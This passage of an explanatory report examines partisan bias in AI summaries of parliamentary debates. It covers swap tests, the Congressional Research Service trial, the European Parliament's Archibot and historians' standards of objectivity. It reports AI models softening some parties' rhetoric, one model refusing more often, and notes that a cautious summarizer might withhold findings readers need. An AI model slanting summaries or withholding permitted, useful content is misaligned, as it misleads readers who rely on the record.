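EBI(*x*) = (1/*n*) Σ [*R*(*x*, *i*) − *R*(–, *i*)] × 100%.

For example, if a model supports 60 of 100 unlabeled motions but only 52 of them under party *x*'s name, the index is −8 percent.

The clearest pattern was that models supported a motion less when it carried the name of a right-wing conservative or far-right party, such as Spain's Vox or the Dutch Party for Freedom. GPT-4o mini showed this strongly in all three countries. Mistral's model was one exception, becoming less favorable to nearly every Norwegian party. Gains in support were smaller and less consistent, though one of Meta's Llama models became more favorable to many parties. All the models were small or old by 2026 standards,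 so current models may behave differently.

A model that changes its vote when a motion's sponsor changes is not necessarily prejudiced. If a motion calls for "a review of asylum procedures", the sponsor's name helps indicate whether the review is likely to make them stricter, and a human legislator would take that into account. This justification is weaker for a summary, which should report what the motion proposes. The experiment shows that a party's name can change a model's response to identical text, but it does not show that the name changes a summary.

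*Benchmarking Gender and Political Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) tested a related skill by asking models to predict how members of the European Parliament voted. The predictions were more accurate for left-leaning and centrist groups than for others. At the extremes, they were more accurate for the far right than for the far left. Some groups may vote more predictably, so this is weak evidence of political preference in the models. But it suggests that when a model fills a gap in the record by guessing, its guesses will be more accurate for some parties than for others.

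### When the evidence is poor

In *Polistemics*, the study closest to how an archive assistant works, Peters, Hollbeck and colleagues (2026) gave three models a passage about a party's position and asked what the party thought. The passages came from official voting guides in which parties explained their own positions for the 2025 German and Dutch elections. The researchers then damaged the evidence in several ways. Three smaller models judged whether each answer was faithful to the passage, free of steering, and appropriately certain.

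| Evidence supplied | What the researchers did | Average score, German parties |
|---|---|---|
| Clear | Gave the party's explanation in a standard form | 97% |
| Noisy | Placed it among four similar but irrelevant passages | Within 1 point of clear |
| Counterfactual | Replaced it with the position of a distant opponent | Within 1 point of clear |
| Absent | Removed it | 86% |
| Vague | Rewrote it to blur the position | 85% |
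| Contradictory | Added a conflicting passage | 80% |

When the evidence was clear, the models treated the parties similarly, and every German party scored between 94 and 99 percent. The gaps were larger when the evidence was poor. Averaged over the conditions, the highest- and lowest-scoring German parties were 4.7 points apart for GPT-5.4, 8.3 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 11.9 for Qwen3.6 Flash. When the passage was missing, Qwen scored 28 points lower on the left-wing party Die Linke than on the other parties, largely because it answered from memory more often.

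When Claude answered from memory, 93 percent of its answers matched the party's real position. But a reader of a legislative archive wants to know what the documents contain, and memory is least reliable for small parties, new parties and parties that have recently changed position. GPT-5.4 always declined to answer when the evidence was missing, so models can avoid answering from memory.

The counterfactual condition is a kind of swap test because it attributes one party's position to another. The models usually reported the supplied position correctly, but they toned down its language more than they did when given clear evidence. Their average score for preserving a party's rhetoric fell by about 13 points.

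Softening also varied by party even when the evidence was clear, and in Germany the far-right AfD fared worst. Its score improved most when the researchers replaced party names with labels such as "Party A", so the name seems to have caused part of the softening. This result is less certain than the others because the judges disagreed most about softening, no humans checked their verdicts, and a model had rewritten the original passages, which made some of them more intense.

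The main lesson for legislative archives is that swap tests should include unclear evidence as well as clear evidence. A large party may have dozens of clear speeches on a bill, while a small one has a single ambiguous remark. A model that treats both parties fairly when each has a clear passage may still treat the small party less fairly in practice.

### The language of the request

A model's summary may have a different slant in Greek than in English. Amayuelas and colleagues tested 11 models in 16 languages on 14 topics. For each topic and language, each model wrote ten passages for a position, ten against it and ten neutral ones. A classifier trained to distinguish the model's "for" and "against" passages then placed the neutral ones on the scale between them. Their average position is the model's neutral point.

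Language accounted for 62 percent of the systematic variation in the neutral point, and the choice of model accounted for 12 percent. Most of the language effect was specific to particular topics, so no language shifted the neutral point in the same direction on every topic.

Only 12 percent of the variation followed differences in language, model, or topic. The other 88 percent was between passages that shared all three, mainly because the researchers had worded the prompts differently. They also used the same translated phrases for every model, so some of the language effect may come from the translations.

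In the mirrored-request part of the study, the main judge found 14.5 percent of the pairs uneven. Gender, immigration and climate change were the worst topics for every model. The judge found that uneven answers favored supporters of the stated position 11.5 times as often as opponents. On climate change, the positions were for and against "environmental policies", and some of the difference may be justified if the evidence is stronger on one side. Axios' *Anthropic tries to measure bot bias* similarly notes that models focused on accuracy can look biased when the facts favor one side.

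One of the five prompt templates asked for a summary of the main arguments, but the models had to supply the arguments themselves. Language might matter less when models have a transcript to work from. A parliament that serves readers in several languages should still test its summarizer in each language.

### Training for even-handedness

Developers train models to be even-handed and also test them for it. Anthropic rewards Claude for answers that fit written character traits, one of which is to respond so that nobody could identify it as liberal or conservative. A swap test is a natural way to check this training, but Anthropic has not published a comparison of the same model with and without the training.

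Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, tried to get even-handed answers from a model trained on slanted data. They trained a small Llama model on answers written from four editorial perspectives, from strongly progressive to strongly conservative, each labeled with its perspective. They hoped the model would learn to treat slant as dependent on the label. They then asked it to write under a label not used in training, "UNBIASED".

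| Version of the model | Even-handedness on Anthropic's test |
|---|---|
| Trained on slanted answers without labels | 49.8% |
| Trained with the labels shuffled | 49.4% |
| Trained with correct labels | 64.8% |
| No extra training | 82.0% |

Correct labels improved even-handedness by 15 points, and the version with shuffled labels shows that the extra text alone did not cause the gain. But the model was most even-handed before Harris and colleagues trained it, so the labels only partly offset the damage from slanted data. The untrained model refused more often, though, in 8.7 percent of cases compared with 0.5 percent. The grader was also closely related to the model that wrote the training answers, which could have inflated the gain.

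A parliament that trained a model on its own debates would face a similar problem, because nearly every speech is one-sided. Keeping the party labels in the training data would probably help, but the parliament should first check whether a model not trained on the debates does better.

### A swap test for a debate summary

An auditor can use the invented 100-seat chamber for a swap test of summaries. The labels "party A" and "party B" have no political associations, so the auditor needs real party names, such as Democratic and Republican. In the original transcript, party A's speeches are labeled Democratic and party B's are labeled Republican. In the exchanged transcript, these labels are swapped throughout. Party C's members are independents in both.

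When the parties are exchanged, the speeches, their order and the number of seats behind each position stay the same. The bill should be one that either party could plausibly propose, and the speeches should contain no slogans or famous names that reveal a party. The auditor then has the model write perhaps fifty 300-word summaries of each version.

Suppose the average word counts are as follows.

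| | Original labels | Exchanged labels |
|---|---|---|
| Party A's speeches | 160 (as Democrats) | 140 (as Republicans) |
| Party B's speeches | 90 (as Republicans) | 110 (as Democrats) |
| Party C's speeches | 50 | 50 |

Either set of speeches gets 20 more words when it carries the Democratic label. An auditor who saw only the original version would find that party A got 70 more words than party B and might blame party bias for the whole gap. The exchange shows that the speeches and the parties' roles in the debate account for 50 of those words and the labels for the other 20.

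To check whether a 20-word difference could be due to chance, the auditor can randomly split all the summaries into two equal groups, thousands of times. If the random groups rarely differ by as much as the original groups, the label effect is probably real.

A model might write that a speaker "warned" of higher costs when labeled a Democrat but "complained" about them when labeled a Republican, and word counts would not detect the difference. The auditor should therefore hide the party names, have people mark each reporting verb as favorable, neutral or doubtful, and compare the verbs used for the same speech under each label. The auditor should also compare the order in which the summaries present the parties' cases. If party A's case comes first in 80 percent of the summaries when its members are labeled Democrats and 50 percent when they are labeled Republicans, the label affects what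 readers see first.

The auditor should repeat the test with weaker evidence, for instance by making one party B speech ambiguous, since *Polistemics* found the largest party gaps under such conditions.

A pass would show that party names alone did not noticeably change the coverage, verbs or order for these speeches. It would not show that the summary used a good baseline, because a model that gave party B ten words under either label would pass. The test would also not detect neglect of people who speak mid-debate or a tilt toward the proposal, because both would affect the two versions equally. Because the speeches are identical, a model could pass and still do worse with the vocabulary that a real party uses, a problem that can only be found with real speeches.

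If a model fails the test, the developer can replace party names with codes before the model reads the transcript and restore the names afterwards. This should help if the names are the cause, but the developer would need to rerun the test. In Germany, anonymous labels led models to soften the AfD's language less, but when the evidence was vague, the labels lowered GPT's and Qwen's scores for BSW, a new party.

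## Institutional memory: what happens when the summary is read in place of the record

An auditor can compare a summary with the transcript, but an ordinary reader may see only the summary and miss whatever it leaves out about the debate. If enough officials, journalists and citizens rely on similar summaries, the legislature's institutional memory could develop the same gaps. Institutional memory is what an institution and those who deal with it can recall and retrieve about its past decisions and the reasons for them.

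Recall and retrieval can fail separately. Suppose opponents of a bill won an exemption for small firms thirty years ago. If everyone who negotiated it has retired, current staff may not think to look for the exemption, even though it is still in the archive. If the search tool doesn't cover committee papers, a veteran may remember the negotiation but be unable to prove it happened.

Several groups keep a legislature's memory. Clerks keep the texts and votes, and archivists preserve and catalog older papers. Research services answer questions about past laws. *CRS, AI, and Congress's Information Problem*, an issue of the First Branch Forecast newsletter, reports that the Congressional Research Service answered 75,000 requests from congressional offices in fiscal 2024 and wrote 6,500 bill summaries. Long-serving members and staff remember bargains that nobody wrote down.

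### An argument in four premises

The worry that machine summaries will distort this memory can be set out as an argument:

1. People read the summary and not the record.
2. The errors in different summaries lean the same way, because a few models write most of them.
3. People and later models reuse the summaries as sources.
4. Corrections do not reach the texts that reused a faulty summary.

If all four premises are true, what people remember of the past will shift even though the record stays the same. If the second were false, errors in different summaries would partly cancel out, and if the fourth were false, the errors would not last. The argument also depends on a slanted summary changing what its readers believe.

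### Who still opens the record

First Branch Forecast argues that congressional staff have no time to search one agency's website after another. dh+lib's *Sifting the Digital Heap*, on AI in government archives, describes users who increasingly expect AI-generated summaries instead of raw documents.

Suppliers are meeting that demand. ProQuest (2026), a database company, offers automatic "key takeaways" inside bills, hearings and the daily Congressional Record. Some congressional offices build their own tools. Bryan Steil, chairman of the Committee on House Administration, noted in published opening remarks that Representative Keith Self's staff made one that summarizes newly introduced bills.

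All this is good evidence that people want summaries and can get them easily, but weak evidence that they read only the summary, because a summary might also lead someone to a document they would never have found. An archive could test this with its server logs, by counting how many people who receive a machine-written answer then open a document it cites.

### Shared errors

Suppose each summary of a debate has a 20 percent chance of leaving out the main objection. If a reader consults five summaries whose errors are independent, there is about a 6 percent chance that most of them omit the objection. If the same model wrote all five, and either all of them omit it or none do, the chance is 20 percent, and reading more summaries does not help.

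Congress uses a short list of AI products. Both chambers use ChatGPT, Gemini and Copilot, according to FedScoop's *CRS tried to use AI, but less than 3% of results met* (2026). Microsoft has relied heavily on OpenAI's models for Copilot, so there may be less variety among the three than there appears to be.

But the second premise requires that the models make the same errors, not only that there are few of them. Most of the models that Cunningham and colleagues tested neglected mid-debate speakers, but some favored the first speakers and others the last. Researchers have found only two debates in which models presented contested provisions as agreed, and those models came from one developer. Studies of news summaries differ on which party benefits. There is therefore some evidence that models neglect the same speakers, but little that they favor the same party.

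### The Congressional Research Service trial

The Congressional Research Service kept faulty machine-written summaries out of institutional memory by refusing to publish them, though it had strong reasons to want the technology to work. Members have introduced more than 14,000 bills in the current Congress, and the Service has 12 people to summarize them, according to FedScoop.

The Library of Congress, which includes the Service, was already experimenting with machine-written bill summaries when the Committee on House Administration surveyed AI use in 2023 and 2024. Bloomberg Law's *AI Models to Help Summarize Bills Being Developed in Congress* (2024) reported that the Service was developing five generative models for the task by March 2024. The Service's interim director, Robert Newlen, also had staff review some AI summaries that Politico was selling to subscribers. According to FedScoop,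 he said they "did not pass the test".

On June 25, 2026, Newlen's successor, Karen Donfried, told the Committee on House Administration that the Service had tested six models on about 1,000 bills over two years. Less than 3 percent of the results met its standards for accuracy, coherence, relevance and objectivity. FedScoop reported that members were "stunned".

The published accounts do not fully agree on the size of the trial. FedScoop counts bills, while Legis1, a legislative news platform, counts 3,000 AI-generated summaries. Both could be right if each of the 1,000 bills got three summaries on average, rather than one from each of the six models. In that case, fewer than 90 summaries passed.

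The age of the models matters more. First Branch Forecast's *Pulling Threads* describes the trial as a 2024 test of six proprietary systems, which is hard to reconcile with "over two years" unless the work began earlier or continued later. Nobody has publicly named the six. Given the 2024 reports, at least some probably dated from 2023 or 2024, so the result is poor evidence about the models congressional staff use now.

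The trial also can't show how often the models were politically slanted, because a summary had to meet four standards at once to pass. If the standards were independent and equally likely to be met, a 42 percent pass rate on each would produce 3 percent overall (0.42⁴ ≈ 0.03). The result is consistent with every summary being objective but nearly all being inaccurate, and also with nearly all being slanted. The 3 percent figure therefore neither supports nor removes the worry about partisan chatbot answers that Representative Morgan Griffith raised at the hearing.

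Bills are also an easier test of objectivity than debates because they contain no opposing speeches. A summarizer can still pick up slant from a bill's title or statement of findings, which the sponsors wrote. For example, a model that describes the "Family Fairness Act" as a measure to make taxes fair for families is presenting the sponsors' view as fact.

First Branch Forecast reports that after the hearing, Nick Wagner of the firm Learning Journey AI ran a separate benchmark and found extremely high accuracy at very low cost. Newer models may explain much of the difference, but so may a looser definition of success. Accuracy is only one of the Service's four standards, and a summary that needs one correction might count as a failure in one test and as 95 percent accurate in the other. The Service could settle this by publishing its scores for each standard and having its own reviewers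 grade the output of current models.

Asked at the hearing about a custom model, Donfried, the director of the Congressional Research Service, said the Service was instead breaking the work of summarizing a bill into separate steps, according to the Committee on House Administration. AI could first pick out the bills heading to the floor, so that analysts know which to summarize. The Service plans to test ChatGPT, Claude, Google's AI, Perplexity and Copilot in fiscal 2027.

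### How the result changed in the retelling

Accounts of that hearing show how facts change when people and programs reuse each other's summaries. Legis1 lists all four standards in the body of its article but opens by calling them "accuracy standards". Govly's *The Congressional Research Service and the Future of AI-Enabled Policy Analysis* (2026), a short notice on a site about government contracts, mentions only accuracy. It also presents a past trial as a finding about "current" models. Its heading gives the right date for the hearing, but its text gives June 26, the day after, perhaps because the committee posted its own highlights then.

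It is unclear whether a person or a program wrote Govly's notice. Citizen Portal's *Rep. Lee presses CRS on AI* (2026), which covers a different exchange, is labeled as written by AI. It names the questioner as "Representative J. Lee", but the committee's highlights identify her as Laurel Lee of Florida.

None of these mistakes favors Democrats or Republicans. But they affect the argument about AI, because someone who relies on Govly will think today's models fail on accuracy 97 percent of the time. Each mistake is small, and a busy writer could make any of them while trying to be brief.

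The example supports the third premise for people and websites. It is not evidence that later models will absorb the errors, although they could, because developers train models on large amounts of web text. Errors could also spread if members used a machine summary of an old debate to draft a new speech. The speech would enter the official record, and a later summarizer would treat it as a source.

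The hearing provides only an anecdote for the fourth premise. Some weeks later, First Branch Forecast supplied the trial's date and a warning about its missing methods, but nothing in Govly's notice directs readers to either. A researcher could measure the problem properly by correcting an error in a widely used summary and then checking each month how many texts and chatbots still repeat it.

### Whether a slanted summary changes its readers' minds

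Given the evidence about biased models that Fisher and colleagues cite, a slanted summary plausibly influences its readers, but that evidence doesn't establish this for someone who looks up what happened in a debate. Nobody appears to have published an experiment that gives people differently slanted summaries of the same legislative debate and measures how the summaries influence them.

Such an experiment would need to measure beliefs about the past separately from opinions about policy, because the beliefs about the past matter more for institutional memory. A reader might finish a one-sided summary of the estate tax debate with the same view of the tax as before, yet wrongly believe that hardly anyone in the chamber opposed the cut. A study of persuasion would record no effect on this reader.

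Researchers could randomly assign people to read excerpts from the transcript, a summary with the main objections, or one without them. They could then ask each reader how divided the chamber was, what the losing side wanted, and whether they support the law. Asking again a month later would show whether any differences last. A fourth group should read a newspaper report of the debate, since many people would otherwise rely on one.

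### The European Parliament's archive assistant

While the Congressional Research Service held its summaries back, the European Parliament gave the public a chatbot for its historical archives. The tool, called Ask the EP Archives or Archibot, retrieves documents and uses Anthropic's Claude to write answers from them. Anthropic's *European Parliament expands access to their archives with Claude* reports that the tool opened 2.1 million official documents to people around the world and cut document search and analysis time by 80 percent.

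Anthropic, which sells the model, does not say in its announcement how it arrived at the 80 percent figure. A faster search helps anyone who would otherwise have traveled to the archive. But the figure measures speed, and a tool can save just as much time when its answers are wrong or one-sided.

The number of documents is also a misleading guide to what lies behind an answer. *AI assistants in the archive and the lure of "instant history"* (Finn and Khosrowi, 2026) reports, citing a 2024 description, that the chatbot drew on at most ten documents per question, chosen from 75,000 quality-checked files. The archive then had about 1.5 million files available, so the chatbot could search around 5 percent of them. The site told users to ask about the years 1952 to 1994 and about debates from 1999 to 2004.

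A limit of ten documents can matter a great deal for small parties, because the model cannot summarize objections in speeches that the search leaves out. Suppose that members of a large group made 40 speeches on a directive and members of a small group made two. If the search program picked ten of the 42 at random, it would have a 58 percent chance of missing both of the small group's speeches. A real search ranks speeches by relevance, which could make the odds better or worse.

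The Irish Council for Civil Liberties (ICCL), a campaign group, obtained some of the Parliament's internal documents on the project and criticized it harshly in *How not to deploy generative AI* (2025). The report objects that the Parliament tested the system with only thirty questions, all in French, and documented tests of only two language models, Claude and Amazon's Titan. The Parliament considered no alternative to a language model. Its documents describe the expected users as researchers, archivists and historians, but it opened the tool to everyone without assessing it for the general public. ICCL also reports that the Parliament did no risk or data protection assessment and has no direct contract with Anthropic, because it obtains Claude through the European Commission's agreement with Amazon.

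The complaint about testing is convincing. Even if a system answers thirty questions perfectly, its true error rate could be almost 10 percent. Thirty questions are also too few to show whether it treats eight political groups alike. A test in French does little to show how it performs in Latvian. The objection about the public is also strong, since it relies on the Parliament's own description of whom the tool was for.

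ICCL's best-known example is less secure. It reports that Claude got the first president of the European Commission wrong, but the next sentence says Claude gave "Robert Schuman 7" as the first president of the European Parliament. The first president of the Commission was Walter Hallstein, so Schuman was a plain error if the question was about the Commission. The answer is defensible if the question was about the Parliament, because in 1958 Schuman became the first president of the assembly that later took that name. ICCL suggests that the "7" comes from the address of a Brussels café, but it could equally be a stray reference number. The wording of the test question would show which office was meant.

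Neither Anthropic nor ICCL offers evidence about political balance, such as whether Archibot reports socialist and conservative arguments equally well. Anthropic describes access and speed, and ICCL describes factual errors and procedure.

### Finding documents and interpreting them

Answering the question about the Parliament's first president requires a judgment about when the Parliament began. An even earlier assembly, with Paul-Henri Spaak as its first president, met from 1952. A catalog would list documents about all three bodies and let the reader choose among them, while a chatbot usually makes that choice itself and returns a name.

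Finn and Khosrowi base their argument on this difference between finding documents and interpreting them. They welcome archive assistants as finding aids, since a search in ordinary language can bring together documents that share a theme but no keyword. They object that archives present the same tools as sources of historical answers, without marking where the search ends and interpretation begins. The European Parliament's page, for instance, invited users to type a search and then to enter a question, and suggested asking what the Maastricht Treaty was.

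Finn and Khosrowi argue that this confusion may lead users to forget that people selected and shaped the documents, and that only some have been digitized. Users may also mistake the output for history. A historian chooses sources by stated criteria, asks who made each one and why, sets them in context, and compares the result with other scholars' work. An archive assistant goes almost directly from a few retrieved documents to a finished account, and its users often don't know enough to notice an error. Finn and Khosrowi call the result a conceptual disruption, a term from the philosophy of technology for cases in which a new tool unsettles established categories. The categories in this case include "archivist", "source" and "history".

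They quote a LinkedIn comment on Archibot's launch as an example. The writer was delighted that European history was finally available without intermediaries, filters or opinions. But the Parliament had added an intermediary whose choices are harder to examine than a historian's.

Finn and Khosrowi consider the objection that unreliable histories have always existed and that many people never thought critically about archives. They reply that the assistants make this old problem worse because they are more error-prone and more opaque than the experts they might replace. The point about errors will weaken as models improve, and it may already be out of date for simple questions. The one about opacity will hold up longer, because a reader can look up a historian's other books and political commitments but cannot easily find out why a search program ranked one speech above another. Finn and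 Khosrowi's evidence about users consists mainly of online comments, so it shows that some people misunderstand the tools but not how many.

Their proposals are mostly about presentation:

- State prominently what the tool is for, and distinguish locating documents from answering historical questions.
- Tell users how many documents an answer can draw on, and from what part of the archive.
- Call the output a "document synthesis" instead of an "answer", and avoid slogans such as "Ask the Archives".
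- Publish how developers built and tested the tool, in both a plain and a technical version.
- Let users download their conversations, so that researchers can document how they used the assistant.

Finn and Khosrowi also ask whether a chatbot is the right format at all, since a list of sources does not give the same illusion of completeness. These changes are sensible and easy to make, but they depend on users reading labels. Finn and Khosrowi question how well disclaimers work, and visitors to the Parliament's site can hide Archibot's disclaimer.

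A label that changes with each answer, such as "This synthesis uses ten speeches, none of them by members of the Greens," would be harder to ignore than "AI can make mistakes" and, unlike that warning, would give readers something to act on. The software could produce this label automatically, because the archive already holds each speaker's name and political group.

### The filters people already had

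The strongest objection to this argument is that few people ever read the record. Most learned about debates from journalists, party press offices, lobbyists and colleagues, all of whom selected and reworded what they passed on. Machine summaries should therefore be compared with those accounts, and they may do better. Xia and colleagues found that AI browsers usually toned down partisan news articles, so a reader who used to rely on a partisan outlet might now get a less slanted version.

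Political pressure has shaped even official, nonpartisan accounts. According to First Branch Forecast, pressure from members of Congress made the Congressional Research Service more timid from the 1990s onward. In 2004 management told staff to stay "neutral" in public, which employees understood as an order to reach no conclusions. In 2012 the Service withdrew an economist's report on tax policy after some members disliked its findings, then reissued it with the same conclusions but some weaker language. Kevin Kosar, a former analyst, recalls a time when analysts were not supposed to end a report with a section called "conclusion". First Branch Forecast is a critic of the Service and campaigns to reform it, but the episodes show that people who write official accounts can favor those who might punish them.

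This reply refutes the simple version of the worry, that machine summaries corrupt a memory that used to be accurate, but it is less effective against the second premise. Democratic and Republican press offices err in opposite directions, and everyone knows which is which, so a reader who compares them may notice what each left out. A chatbot on a parliament's own website carries the institution's authority, and if it leaves something out, it may leave it out for every reader.

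Machine summaries may also add to the old filters instead of replacing them. Frédéric Clavert, a historian at the University of Luxembourg's C²DH research center, sees a risk in chatbots that write history "good enough to fit the ideological point of view of one party". A party office that once produced one flattering account of a law could now produce a different one for every constituency.

The effect on institutional memory probably depends on how much attention a measure received. For a famous law, books, newspapers and court cases will contradict a bad summary. Most of the 14,000 bills now before Congress will get no such attention. A machine summary of one of them may be better than no summary, but it could also be the only account anyone ever reads.

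### Links, dated versions and human sign-off

The most common safeguard is to link a summary to the passages behind it. Florman, a congressional staffer, built The Capitol Wire, a website that monitors new bills and uses AI to write summaries with arguments for and against. Roll Call's *Congress has been slow on AI. This staffer tried his own thing* (2026) describes a verification section with page numbers so that users can check the summaries.

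Page numbers in a summary help only if they are real. In December 2025 the International Committee of the Red Cross warned that AI tools were inventing believable references to archival and legal documents, according to Library Learning Space (2026). Software can prevent this by checking that each cited passage exists before a reader sees the summary. Checking automatically that the passage supports the claim is harder.

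Links from the summary to the record also cannot reveal an omission, because an omitted speech has no sentence in the summary to link from. To find omissions, readers need links from each speech or clause in the record to the part of the summary that covers it. Speeches with no link would stand out, so an opposition member could see in a few seconds that the summary had skipped three colleagues, without checking it against the whole transcript.

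A published summary should carry its date, the model's name and instructions, and a list of the documents it used. If staff correct the summary, the old version should stay at its original address with a note on what changed, so that anyone who cited it can find the correction. This would not fix copies on other sites, but it would make the drift easier to trace. A prominent label such as "tested in 2024" might also have stopped Govly from describing the Service's trial as a test of current models.

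Chatbots make versioning difficult because the same question can produce a different answer each time. Two members could quote conflicting accounts of a debate from the parliament's own assistant, and neither could reproduce the other's account. An archive can avoid this by saving every answer under a permanent address, or by having the assistant return a stored, reviewed summary when one exists.

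Donfried told the committee that the Service needs a "highly skilled human in the loop", but a reviewer may approve a text without reading it closely. The day before the hearing, Representative Anna Paulina Luna had to explain why the summary her office had submitted to the House Rules Committee for one of her amendments contained the words "Claude responded". She said most staff use AI. If nobody noticed that phrase, they probably would not have noticed a missing objection either.

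Reviewing 14,000 machine-written summaries for 20 minutes each would take each of the Service's 12 summarizers about 390 hours, or roughly ten weeks. That is feasible, but 20 minutes is only enough time to check a summary's sentences, not to read a long bill and find what the model left out. At two hours per summary, the review would take each summarizer more than a year.

A service could instead thoroughly check its summaries of bills that reach the floor, which the law already requires it to summarize, and check a random sample of the rest. The sample would show whether the model's errors tend to favor one party, or sponsors over opponents, but not whether any particular summary outside the sample is accurate. The service should therefore label each published summary to show whether a person checked it against the full text, checked only its wording, or did not check it.

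## Objectivity and neutrality: historians' professional standards as a test for summaries

Someone who approves a machine-written summary needs to know what to check besides factual errors. Historians have argued for more than a century about how to judge an account of a conflict, and their most useful conclusion is the distinction between neutrality and objectivity, which people often confuse. Neutrality means taking no side. The American historian Thomas Haskell defined objectivity as engaging with rival views in their strongest form, after which the writer may take a side.

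### Novick's history of an ideal

American historians once hoped to be both objective and neutral. Peter Novick's *That Noble Dream* (1988) traces that hope over about a century. In the ideal he described, facts exist before anyone interprets them, the truth about the past is the same for everyone, and the historian is a neutral judge, never an advocate. Historians who held this ideal admired Leopold von Ranke, who in 1824 set out to show the past "as things really were". According to Stack's *Objectivity and the historian* (2025), Ranke wanted historians to "extinguish" their own personalities.

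In Novick's account, the founders of the American historical profession adopted objectivity as their ideal in the late nineteenth century. Propaganda that many historians wrote during the First World War damaged that ideal, and Carl Becker and Charles Beard openly attacked it in the 1930s. After the Second World War, historians rebuilt a more modest version while defending the West against its enemies. From the 1960s they divided into specialties and political camps, and Novick thought they no longer shared any idea of what objectivity was.

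If Novick was right about what objectivity requires, a historian with strong political commitments has to choose between them and good scholarship.

### Haskell's reply

Haskell answered Novick in a 1990 essay, "Objectivity Is Not Neutrality". Novick had made neutrality part of the definition of objectivity, so any evidence that historians take sides counted as evidence that they are not objective. Haskell dropped neutrality from the definition and kept detachment, the ability to step back from one's first reactions and try out views that do not come naturally. He thought Novick had this ability. *That Noble Dream* rejects the ideal of objectivity but treats its defenders fairly, so by Haskell's definition it is objective.

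Detachment channels a historian's passions toward what Haskell calls "collision with rival perspectives" (quoted in Muninn's *Populating the Past*, 2005). The historian anticipates the best objections and answers them. A verdict is then legitimate because readers have seen the case against it.

One weakness of this standard is that the historian who rejects a view also decides whether it got a fair hearing. Haskell relied on other historians to object if the hearing was unfair.

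At a 2013 symposium in Haskell's honor, James Kloppenberg recalled that a teacher had returned one of his student papers with a single question: was he interested in understanding the past or judging it? Kloppenberg said that he is equally interested in both, but that they are different tasks, according to the U.S. Intellectual History Blog's *To Understand and to Judge* (2013).

### Giving no verdict

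Developers usually tell a summarizer of political debates only not to express opinions. This makes it neutral in one sense, but it can still fail Haskell's test if, for example, it gives each side two weak sentences, because that treats neither side fairly.

If a summary gives no verdict, readers have to reach their own, and many will have only the arguments in the summary to work with. Presenting those arguments at full strength therefore matters more than it does in a historian's book, where readers can at least see the author's conclusion and discount it.

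Haskell's idea of a collision also affects how a summary should be laid out. A summary with one section per party, like those of the Italian system ParliamentRAG, can present every party well without showing which arguments got an answer. Placing one party's objection next to another's reply is more useful.

An instruction to give no verdict should apply only to the bill. It should stop a model from writing "The bill was a mistake," but not "Nobody answered the objection about cost," which is a finding about the debate that anyone can check against the transcript. A cautious model might avoid both, although readers need the finding.

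According to another U.S. Intellectual History Blog post, historians should give "a just characterization, not a caricature", and must work hardest on the beliefs most alien to their own. For a language model, the closest equivalent may be the beliefs of parties whose speeches it translates badly. Lerner and Yvon found this problem with speeches by the Greens and the radical left in the European Parliament. Developers could start by running Anthropic's Ideological Turing Test with members of those parties.

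### What historians ask of each other

The American Historical Association's *Statement on Standards of Professional Conduct* (2023) is close to Haskell's position. Integrity "does not mean having no point of view", because every work of history has a limited perspective. The Association nevertheless expects historians to follow some strict rules:

- Do not invent, alter or misrepresent evidence.
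- Do not omit evidence that runs counter to your own interpretation.
- Document sources so that others can retrace your steps and find the gaps.
- Disclose funding or privileges that could bias the findings.
- When working in public roles, be ready to explain your methods, your assumptions and the alternative interpretations.

The rule about contrary evidence applies to most summaries because they contain an interpretation, usually in the first sentence, even though a summarizer is supposed to have none. If a summary opens with "Members broadly welcomed the bill", the contrary evidence is every speech that did not welcome it. An auditor can therefore treat the opening sentence as a thesis and search the transcript for the strongest evidence against it.

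The American Historical Association's advice on AI is narrower, since its *Guiding Principles for Artificial Intelligence in History Education* (2025) covers teaching. In a sample policy, students may ask AI for an article's key points before reading it. They may never copy an AI summary into a literature review without reading the work, or use one to criticize another scholar's approach.

This is a sensible policy for students, but it depends on the reader going on to read the original, and some people who look up a parliamentary debate will not do that. For them, the publisher of the summary has to do the checking the Association expects of students.

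The guidance also warns that AI creates a false sense of certainty about a past that is only partly knowable. This warning applies to legislative records because some subcommittee debates were never recorded. Its claim that AI "has no way to self-correct" is less convincing, since developers can build in corrections, as ParliamentRAG's developers did by having software insert the exact words of each quotation. A separate American Historical Association committee, which began a two-year term in 2025, is to propose standards for using AI in historical research and publishing.

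### The Irving criteria

A libel case produced a more detailed list of standards. David Irving, a British writer on Nazi Germany, sued the American historian Deborah Lipstadt and her publisher, Penguin Books, over her description of him as a Holocaust denier who bent evidence to fit his politics. English law required the defendants to prove the description true. Penguin spent £2.5 million on research, and a team of historians checked Irving's work against his sources. In April 2000 Justice Charles Gray ruled for the defendants.

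Gray saw his job as judging how Irving had handled the evidence, not deciding what had happened in Nazi Germany. He compared Irving's handling of it with that of an "objective historian". Similarly, an auditor of summaries needs to judge how the summary treats the debate, not whether the bill was a good idea.

In *Past Imperfect*, Schneider (2001) drew seven criteria from Gray's judgment and the report of historian Richard Evans, an expert witness for the defense. Each criterion corresponds to something Gray criticized.

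1. **Treat sources with appropriate reservations.** Irving relied on crime statistics from Kurt Daluege, an enthusiastic Nazi.
2. **Do not dismiss counterevidence without considering it.** Irving accepted statements by Hitler's adjutants that Joseph Goebbels's diary and police telegrams contradicted.
3. **Treat evidence even-handedly, without cherry-picking.** Irving cited an order against mass shootings of Jews in Riga as proof that the killing had stopped. Evidence from the same source showed that the order covered only shootings "on that scale" and called for more discretion.
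4. **Mark speculation clearly.** Irving presented his own reading of Heinrich Himmler's notes as proof that Hitler had forbidden the general killing of Jews.
5. **Do not mistranslate documents or mislead by leaving out parts of them.** Irving did both when writing about Hitler's views on the Jews.
6. **Weigh the authenticity of every account, not only the unwelcome ones.** Irving based an inflated death toll for the bombing of Dresden on one document, despite strong reasons to doubt that it was genuine.
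7. **Consider the motives of historical actors.** Irving used accounts of Hitler's meetings with the Romanian and Hungarian leaders without asking what Hitler wanted from them.

Schneider suggests a possible eighth criterion, which is not to support a claim solely with evidence from another period. A summarizer would break it by relying only on a senator's speech from after the *Hamdan* ruling to show what Congress intended in 2005.

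Gray's reasoning about Auschwitz shows objectivity without neutrality. In the text of the judgment on the website Holocaust Denial on Trial, he admits that he had supposed the evidence of mass killing in gas chambers there to be compelling, and says that he set this preconception aside. He grants several of Irving's points. The surviving plans and letters contain little clear evidence of gas chambers for killing people, the camp needed some of its poison gas to fumigate clothes, and some witnesses may have exaggerated. Gray then explains why the documents, the redesign of a building and the similar accounts of many witnesses together outweigh these points. He concluded, as The Independent reported, that no fair-minded historian would have serious cause to doubt that the gas chambers existed. A neutral judgment that only listed the points on each side would have misled its readers.

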